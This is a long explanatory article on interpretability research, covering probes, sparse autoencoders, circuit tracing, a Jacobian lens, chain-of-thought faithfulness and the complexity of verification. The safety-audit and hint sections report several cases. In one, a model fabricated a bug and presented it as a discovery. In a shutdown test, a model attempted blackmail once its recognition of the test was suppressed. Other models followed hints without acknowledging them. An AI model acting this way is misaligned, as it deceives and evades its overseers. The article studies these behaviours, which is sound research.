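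Much of this depended on the task. It has only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers could check every one, and the trigonometry was already known. Even for this task, an explanation of one network may not fit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for a 113-hour clock, and that changing the training settings led to different circuits.

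### Probes

The cheapest tool for large models makes no attempt to explain a computation. A linear probe checks whether a model's activations contain information about a property that the researcher has chosen, such as whether a request is harmful. The researcher runs many harmful and many harmless requests through the model, records the activations at one layer, and averages each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction. Here is an example with three activations per request, where a real model would have thousands:

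| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of harmful requests | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Average of harmless requests | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Difference (the direction) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | |
| A new request | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The probe uses the direction to compute a score, multiplying and adding as the later layer did in the pentagon example. The new request scores 3.0, above the halfway mark of 1.5, so the probe classifies it as harmful. Other linear probes find their direction by training a small classifier, but they use the direction in the same way.

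In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes trained on an open model, Gemma 2 9B, could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To make the task hard, they included some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, and some harmless requests that contained a harmful text but only asked the model to repeat it in capitals. The probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak that were not in their training data. The team had not expected such good results and thought that probes could already be used to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little computation.

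Researchers have to choose what a probe looks for, and the probe may learn to detect something else. In the DeepMind team's original data, the harmful and harmless requests also differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to detect the brackets. A probe may also pick up information that the model contains but never uses. Researchers can test for this by adding the probe's direction to the model's activations, or removing it, and checking whether the model's behavior changes. In an online discussion of the DeepMind work between the interpretability researcher Sam Marks and others, one participant reported that directions from trained probes classify well but fail this test, while a simple difference of averages does well at both. This was an informal account of a 2023 project, but it is a reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as proof that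 it has found part of the model's mechanism.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to find features that nobody had named beforehand. An autoencoder of this kind takes a model's activations, x, and computes a strength for each feature on a long list, usually much longer than the list of activations. Most strengths should come out as zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds these up to get a reconstruction, x̂. In the classic version, training minimises

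loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all feature strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, which keeps the autoencoder from discarding information. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes it to use few features. Engineers choose λ to set the balance between the two. With λ at zero, the autoencoder could use any set of features that rebuilt the activations, and with a very large λ it would turn every feature off. The feature directions have to keep a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty without using fewer features, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

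In the previous section's pentagon, a text whose only feature is French produces the activations (1, 0). The autoencoder can rebuild these exactly with the French feature at strength 1, or with cooking and legal language at 1.62 each. The penalty favours the smaller total strength, so it correctly favours French, at 1, over the other pair, at 3.24. But a French football report produces (0.19, 0.59), which the autoencoder can rebuild with French and football at a total of 2, or with cooking alone at 0.62. Here the penalty favours cooking, which is wrong. Such mistakes can happen when features overlap this heavily, and they should be rarer in a large model, where features overlap less.

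It is hard to check whether an autoencoder has found a language model's true features, since nobody has a list of them to compare with. Researchers have mostly judged autoencoders by how well they rebuild the activations and by how easily a person or another model can describe the features. Neither measure is reliable. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found features that scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. This is likely because text has a lot of structure of its own, and some of it remains after a random network processes the text. A feature with a clear label may therefore reflect a pattern in the text and reveal little about what the model learned.

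*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### Whether autoencoders help with anything

The DeepMind team chose a more practical test. They reasoned that a good list of features should make some task easier, so they used the features to detect harmful requests and compared them with ordinary probes. A single feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features did well on requests similar to those examples but clearly worse than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when the team gave it the activations rebuilt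 by the autoencoder, which had apparently lost some of the information the probe needed.

Autoencoders did help the team notice the brackets, but Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods can reveal such flaws too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* they tested probes in difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels, where a list of readable features should help, and autoencoders brought no consistent gain. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* they describe how promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong alternative.

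After these and other disappointments, the DeepMind team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Marks objected that even a perfect list of features might not make a better classifier, so the experiment was hardly a test of the list. Another participant suggested that the autoencoder may have found the model's own concept, which almost matches "harmful" as people use the word. The participant called it "schmarmful" and proposed testing whether the features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a fairer test, but autoencoders have yet to pass it. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that more than one experiment had changed his mind. He argued that if autoencoders were as big an advance as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. Marks accepted that this counts against the hope of a complete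 and accurate inventory of a model's concepts. But he had wanted only a rough sorting, and he thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions of it should be useful already.

### Tracing one answer through the network

Even a good list of features does not show how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a method for tracing these links in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input. Each of its features can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones. The training objective again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Substituting these features for the neurons produces a replacement model, which behaves roughly like the original but has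 parts that are easier to read.

The replacement model only roughly reproduces the original. The researchers tested their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model on ordinary text, leaving out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with great confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. To study a particular prompt, they therefore copy the attention patterns from the original and add an error term wherever the two models differ. This makes the output match exactly, but the error terms supply whatever the features miss, and no one can interpret them.

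With attention fixed, each feature affects later features in proportion to its activation. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 connects it to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 1.5 to that feature. The researchers calculate all these contributions and draw them as an attribution graph, in which the points are features and the lines are contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. Software removes the unimportant parts, typically cutting the number of points to a tenth while losing 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines remain, and a person groups features with related meanings by hand.

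Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because a graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it by changing activations in the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, the model answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026), which aims to automate reading such graphs, reports that other researchers have found very similar steps in the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

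Their best-known finding came from a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Haiku completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed them there and switched on a feature for "green", the likely last word changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. This is strong evidence that, at least in this poem, the model picked out candidate rhymes in advance, even though it produces one token at a time. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model improvised the others or the transcoder missed the plan.

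Judging by their own impressions, the researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One known gap is that the graphs show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have hardly any influence, probably because it worked mainly by directing attention.

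### Words the model has not written

A method from July 2026 gives up the step-by-step account in exchange for a much quicker reading. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to know which words a model's activations incline it to say, either immediately or later on. If someone nudges the activations at a middle layer, the residual stream at the last layer shifts as well, at that token and at the ones after it. For small nudges, the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a grid of numbers called a Jacobian records the proportions. The researchers averaged these grids over a thousand prompts to get one grid, J, for each layer. Leaving out a scaling step,

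word scores = U × J × h

where h is the list of activations and U is the model's own final step, which turns the last layer's numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The averaging matters because it filters out what the activations happen to do in one particular text. The highest scores give a short list of words that a person can read. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

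The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy out a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but when it was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at the middle layers and "seven" at later ones. In another test, the model had to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer" just before it answered. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "rugby".

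That last result follows partly from the method, since the lens finds directions by their effect on words. In a more informative experiment, the researchers represented each concept by a difference of averages, much as in the probe above, and split it into a part that lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically made up only 6–7% of the variation. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

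Gurnee and his co-authors compare these directions to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that people become aware of information when the brain broadcasts it to many of its specialised processes. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They were not fully independent of the work, because the Anthropic report changed during their exchanges with one of its authors, partly in response to their questions. The blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

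The lens makes only a small part of the model's activity readable, though some kinds of reasoning depend on that part. About 25 lens directions are meaningfully active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations. When the researchers removed the strongest ones, Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. But under the heaviest version of this removal, its accuracy dropped to almost zero on questions that need several silent steps, like the one about Dallas.

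It also reads that part imperfectly. Most of its words are single tokens, so the idea of a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material that a model reads) shows up as two separate words, "prompt" and "injection". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Some of the lists still make no sense to anyone.

### Internal readings in safety audits

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous or dishonest behaviour and describe the results in a document called a system card. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case in which the model searched for recent interpretability research and an automated tester returned fabricated news about Anthropic. The model ignored the news and reported made-up research progress. Judging from the output alone, the model could have been careless. When Gurnee and his colleagues applied the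 lens to the fabricated news, it showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently recognised the news as an attack.

They also examined cases from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to find a bug in software, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" before any such word appeared in its text. Readings like these can help an auditor tell a mistake from deliberate deception. But these are selected examples, and someone who already knows what the model did will more easily see meaning in a list of words.

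Interventions provide firmer evidence. In one test scenario, an AI assistant reads in a company's emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the assistant that day. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71% of them its reasoning included a remark that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the lens directions for 28 words and fragments such as "fake" and "scenario". The remarks fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. When it declined, it usually did so on ethical grounds. Some of the 28 words have other uses, so removing their directions may have changed more than the model's recognition of the test, and 7% is not a reliable estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in a real company. But the experiment does show that the model avoided blackmail in all the original runs partly because it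 recognized the test.

In his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argued that the tools miss too much for the absence of warning signs to show that a model is not deceiving people, and that interpretability should be one safeguard among several. The lens does not overturn this argument, since Gurnee and his co-authors warn that well-practised computations can bypass the directions it reads, so a sufficiently ingrained harmful behaviour might never show up.

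A reading from the lens is more useful when it shows something alarming than when it shows nothing wrong. Gurnee and his colleagues also tried the lens on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias", and in one disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These tests are valuable because researchers know the right answer in advance, as they did for modular addition. Bad behaviour that nobody planted may be harder to spot.

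### What share of a model's behaviour people can explain

Nobody has a trustworthy percentage for how much of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) researchers understand. Anthropic said in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it did not understand how models do most of what they do. Cammarata's neuron audits have since produced much higher figures, but for single neurons. Attribution graphs gave insight on a quarter of prompts, but most of the mechanism remained unexplained in each of those.

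In principle, researchers could measure the share of a large model they understand as they did for modular addition, by running the explanation in place of the network and seeing how much worse the output gets. The 50% match between the 18-layer model and its replacement is one such measurement, but it overstates how much people understand, because a person would still have to understand all the replacement's features and how they combine.

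A higher match would not be enough either. When Gurnee and his colleagues removed the strongest lens directions while the model processed ordinary text, its next-token predictions changed little at most positions, but the same treatment badly damaged its ability to reason in several steps. An explanation that left out those directions could therefore score well on ordinary text and contain almost nothing about how the model reasons. Researchers have to measure the share separately for each behaviour that people care about. For blackmail, they could use a model's activations in situations they had not studied before to predict whether it would go through with the threat, then let it run and count how often they were right.

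## Does a model's own explanation show how it reached its answer?

An auditor can also ask a model why it did something. Chatbots answer such questions readily and in plain words, but they produce the answer token by token, like all their other text. No separate part of the system looks up what the neurons did and reports it.

The explanation could still be accurate. Attention layers can carry information from the tokens where the model worked out its answer to the tokens where it explains that answer, so the explanation may draw on some trace of the calculation. But developers train models on explanations that people wrote and then on people's ratings, and a rater who cannot see the calculation cannot reward a model for describing it correctly.

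Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the answer. A judge who decides a case on a hunch and then finds a sound legal argument for the verdict has given a good justification but an unfaithful explanation. People easily mistake a language model's justification for a faithful explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 papers that used chain of thought, the text a model writes as reasoning before its answer, and estimated that 244 also treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among the medical papers, the figure was 16 of 42.

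### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit exactly. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

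When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation showed the same features behind "95" as before. The explanation is partly right, since the model does use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of a carried 1.

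Lindsey and colleagues think the model's explanation of how it adds differs from its actual method because it learns to explain and to add separately. Its explanations imitate those in its training data, which mostly describe the method that schools teach. It learns to add through corrections to its weights, and nothing in that process makes the method it uses match the one it describes.

The last-digit feature was also active in a list of citations, where nobody had asked for a sum, when the model was about to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, so the year should end in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is evidence that the feature is not just a by-product of the researchers' tools.

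Other models also seem to add in ways that people don't. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by rotating the helix, much as the small network in the previous section added on a circle. A helix suits addition because the distance along it can represent a number's size while the position around it represents something that repeats, such as the last digit.

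### Whether models can report their internal states

The addition example shows one false report, but to test whether a model can ever report its internal states, researchers need a state they already know, which they can plant themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told each model that they might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then added a direction that represents a concept on some trials and nothing on others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar design, with a prompt stating that half the trials are controls. To succeed, the model must report an injection and name the right concept or a closely related one.

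When the injected concept was text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and identified it. It reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have guessed from its own text that someone had tampered with it. The information must have come from its activations.

Even at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 passed this test only about 20% of the time, and the other models did worse. It also described the injected thought as "overly intense", which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats as a possible embellishment that the prompt's wording encouraged. A single reply can therefore mix a real report with invention, and the reader cannot tell them apart. Noticing one strong, artificial concept is also much simpler than describing the several steps behind a sum.

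### Explanations computed from outside

An image classifier cannot explain its answers in words, so researchers have long computed explanations for them. A saliency map shows how strongly a slight change in each pixel would affect the output. The map uses the same kind of slope as gradient descent, but taken with respect to the input instead of the weights.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), explains a model's output without access to the model's weights. It makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words or greying out patches of a photo, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. When Ribeiro and his co-authors tried it on a classifier they had deliberately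 trained on photos of wolves in snow and huskies without snow, LIME highlighted the snow.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players. It measures how much the output changes when a feature of the input is added, and averages this over every order in which the features could be added. (Software usually estimates the average, because the number of orders soon becomes enormous.) The nine-number network from the first section is small enough to do by hand. Take the input (1, 1), for which the right output is 0, and let 0 stand for an absent input:

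| Order | Change when x₁ is added | Change when x₂ is added |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 0 → 1, so +1 | 1 → 0, so −1 |
| x₂ first | 1 → 0, so −1 | 0 → 1, so +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Both inputs score 0, although switching off either one would change the answer. The comparing network gets its answers by a different method but receives the same scores, because its outputs are the same in all four cases. SHAP can help show which inputs a model's output depends on, but these scores contain no information about how the network combines the inputs.

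Slopes depend on the weights, but a saliency map may still not show the difference between the two networks. On the input (1, 0.9), both networks give 0.1. Raising x₁ a little lowers the counting network's output and raises the comparing network's. But the early maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed only the size of each slope, not its sign, and here the size is 1 for both inputs in both networks.

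Later methods produced cleaner maps that picked out the object in a photo, and people found them convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end, and drew the maps again. The randomised network could no longer classify anything, so a map of its reasons should have changed completely. Maps of the plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers were random. They still outlined the object and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that finds outlines.

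Nie, Zhang and Patel gave a mathematical reason the same year, showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. But in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that the tasks used in the test, rather than the methods, might have caused some of the other failures. Heap and his co-workers later applied the same idea to a newer tool by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights.

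### Hints that change the answer

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. This seems better than an explanation written afterwards, because the text can affect the answer. Sometimes the text clearly matches the model's internal computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found active features for the step it wrote down, the square root of 64. But when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers could find no trace of it. This is weak evidence by itself, because their tools miss a lot. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and chose intermediate steps that would lead there, which is stronger evidence of a mismatch.

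Researchers can also test for this without looking inside the model. They ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases when it switched to the hinted option, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

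Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of the cases where they switched to it, with a range from 40% to 90%, and a model's size had little to do with its rate. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| Hint | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
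| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% here, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge, another language model, may have accepted more as an acknowledgement. The choice of judge makes a large difference. A second method, which began with a keyword search, put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%. The keyword search counts a mention of the professor as an acknowledgement even if the model then writes as if it had worked out the answer independently, while the stricter judge checks whether the reasoning depends on the hint.

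Some of the switches may also be luck, because a model that changes its answer at random will sometimes land on the hinted option. In those cases, the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method to make reasoning more faithful, tests models with open-ended questions to make such accidents less likely. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but models fail to mention hints far too often for luck to be the whole explanation.

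People who use a chatbot may read only its final answer, which is even less informative than its chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. He thinks this suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A more ordinary explanation is that models have learned to write final answers as short summaries of the solution.

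### Newer models and less obvious cues

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model only questions it could usually answer, and put a wrong answer in a tag next to each question. Every model followed this hint without mentioning it more often than it chose the same wrong answer when there was no hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but only 3 for two of the open models, or about two of the 60 questions in the test. The problem therefore persists in newer models, though its size varies a great deal between them.

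These tests put the hint where a person would notice it, but an agent, which uses tools over many steps, gets much of its information from emails, files and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's political views. They counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to those views, considering only answers that followed them.

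All 15 models acknowledged the influence of the user's views less often when they had to infer those views from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary. They also did so less often when the material arrived through a tool than when the same words were in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Asking the models to name the source of everything they used did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues used a strict standard, under which a model fails if it mentions the user's views and then merely happens to agree with them. Rates from a second judge model were higher for every model but followed the same pattern.

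### What an omission means

A model can omit a hint from its explanation and still reason honestly in some sense. Suppose it reads that a professor favours option C, reconsiders C, and finds an argument for it, which it writes down and relies on. The text omits why the model reconsidered C, but the argument may be what produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

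In other cases the written argument seems to play little part in producing the answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes read a model's activations before it had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use the hint as accurately as another language model that had read the whole chain of thought. Dhoot and colleagues also followed an open model, OLMo-3, through its stages of training. After the first stage of training on worked examples, it often derived the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed and wrote that it would go with the hint without being sure why. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, it followed the hint less often. But when it did, it was more likely to construct an argument that ended at the hinted answer and present this as its own reasoning.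 These effects of preference training may not hold in other families of models.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, suggests thinking of a model's chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than an account of how it reasoned. A person's scratchpad for a tax return won't mention that a friend recommended claiming a deduction, but it will contain the sums that were too long to do in their head, and someone checking the return can learn a lot from them.

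### When the text has to carry the computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before producing each token. It can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, then reading it back and continuing from there. On a long enough problem, some of the computation therefore has to pass through the text. Researchers can test whether a model relies on its chain of thought by cutting the chain short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. Young notes that when Lanham and co-workers ran these tests on Claude models in 2023, the effect varied substantially from task to task.

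Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this reasoning to hints in 2025, and Dhoot and colleagues repeated their experiment on the 11 models. The hint gave the wrong answer as a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and stands for option C. With these hints, most models silently gave the hinted answer barely more often than they would have chosen it without a hint. For GPT-5.5 the difference fell from 38 percentage points to 5. Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but it almost always showed the calculation.

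The experiment cannot show which of two reasons explains the drop. The models may be unable to do the calculation without writing it out, or they may be less likely to act on a hint once they have spelled it out. Either would help someone reading the text, but only the first would guarantee that the calculation appears there.

Models also differ in how much they can work out without writing anything down. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much accuracy each model lost when it had to decode a hint without writing anything first. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, GPT-5.5 lost 44 to 56 percentage points and Opus 4.8 lost at most 12. These hints are easier to decode than they look, because they require only the product's remainder after division by 4, which depends on just the last two digits of each number. Still, a developer who had tested only GPT-5.5 could not assume that Opus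 4.8 would need to write out the same calculation.

Models often wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it without writing it out. Across all the models and kinds of calculation, they followed a hint without showing the work at most 30% of the time. Current reasoning is therefore more readable than the architecture requires, but training produced this tendency, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that further training could remove it.

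OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) stated that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company said it was still investigating and that the results showed a need to check models in ways that do not depend on the chain of thought.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times. In principle, such a model can do more steps before it writes a token, so fewer of them need to appear in the text. The safety experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide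 standard for keeping chains of thought open to monitoring.

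## Must a capable system be opaque?

If looped transformers make a model's reasoning harder to read, companies can choose not to build them. Some researchers doubt that any design or tool could make large networks fully readable. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio said in an October 2024 talk that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect people ever to work out what happens inside neural networks, though they might find interesting clues. He hoped instead for systems whose reasoning divides into parts that people can interpret.

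Calling networks unknowable means claiming that no future tool could explain them, which is much stronger than saying that nobody can explain them now. The most precise arguments for such a limit come from computer science.

### Proving something about every input

A proof can cover every possible input to a network, including those nobody has tested. Suppose the two inputs of the counting network from the first section can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and someone wants to prove that its output never exceeds 1. Each hidden neuron is either on and outputs its sum, or off and outputs zero. For any fixed choice of on and off, the network computes a weighted sum. The sum in h₁ is never negative in this range, so checking two cases, h₂ off and h₂ on, covers all the infinitely many possible inputs. If h₂ is off, the inputs add up to at most 1, and the output equals their sum. If h₂ is on, the inputs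 add up to more than 1, and the output is 2 minus their sum, which is less than 1.

The number of possible cases doubles with every neuron, so 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of networks like this is NP-complete. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to confirm once found. Here, a solution is an input that violates the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. But nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though this has not been proved.

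The result also concerns the worst case. It implies that any method will be slow on some networks, but not necessarily on the ones people want to check. In the same paper, Katz and his co-authors proved several properties of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never report this when it is close and on a collision course.

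The Reluplex algorithm first lets a neuron's output be inconsistent with its input, then repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a neuron into on and off cases only when repairs fail, and many neurons never need splitting. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the number of cases can still explode, but the method has shown promise on larger networks than its predecessors could handle. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet.

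Three hundred neurons is still very few compared with the about 1.3 million in the largest Gemma 3. And people can only prove a property that they can write as a formula. They can write one using the distance between two aircraft, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

A network may remain a black box even after someone has proved something about it. Katz and colleagues describe the structure of large networks as incomprehensible to humans, and they proved properties of the aircraft networks without needing to understand how those networks worked. The difficulty of such proofs therefore seems a poor measure of how hard networks are to understand.

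### Searching for circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies a problem closer to what interpretability researchers do: deciding whether a network contains a set of neurons, within a given size limit, that by itself produces the same output as the whole network on one input. A network of only 40 neurons has about a trillion possible sets. The paper proves that many questions of this kind are NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. They remain hard for shallow networks, and many remain hard even if an approximate answer is acceptable.

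They also found easier questions. A researcher can delete a network's neurons one at a time until the output changes. The set that remained just before the change is enough to produce the output, and it contains at least one neuron that it needs to do so. It may also contain many neurons that do nothing useful. This search is quick because it takes at most one deletion per neuron, and the resulting set may be good enough for deciding where to intervene.

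Adolfi and colleagues defend their use of the worst case by saying that researchers know too little about real networks to assume anything more favourable, and that experiments suggest the problem is at least as hard in practice as the theory implies. Existing methods often give different answers about which circuit is responsible for a behaviour, or find one that does not behave like the full model. This is a good reason to doubt that an automatic search will succeed. But the methods may fail for other reasons, and people can understand a network without finding its smallest circuit. Nanda and colleagues explained the modular-addition network by recognising trigonometry in its weights, not by trying every set of its 512 neurons.

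Cryptography provides a more worrying case. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that an observer with realistic computing power could learn nothing from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to the counting and comparing networks and restricted their inputs to 0 and 1, a reader could not tell which was which.

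This shows that no practical tool could read every possible network from its weights alone. It leaves open whether trained networks are readable, since gradient descent is not designed to scramble them. To avoid relying on the weights alone, the Center plans to have software monitor training and record each new structure as it forms. Stein and Raidl's argument that people cannot follow training suggests this will be difficult, though software might be able to follow what people cannot.

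### Computations without shortcuts

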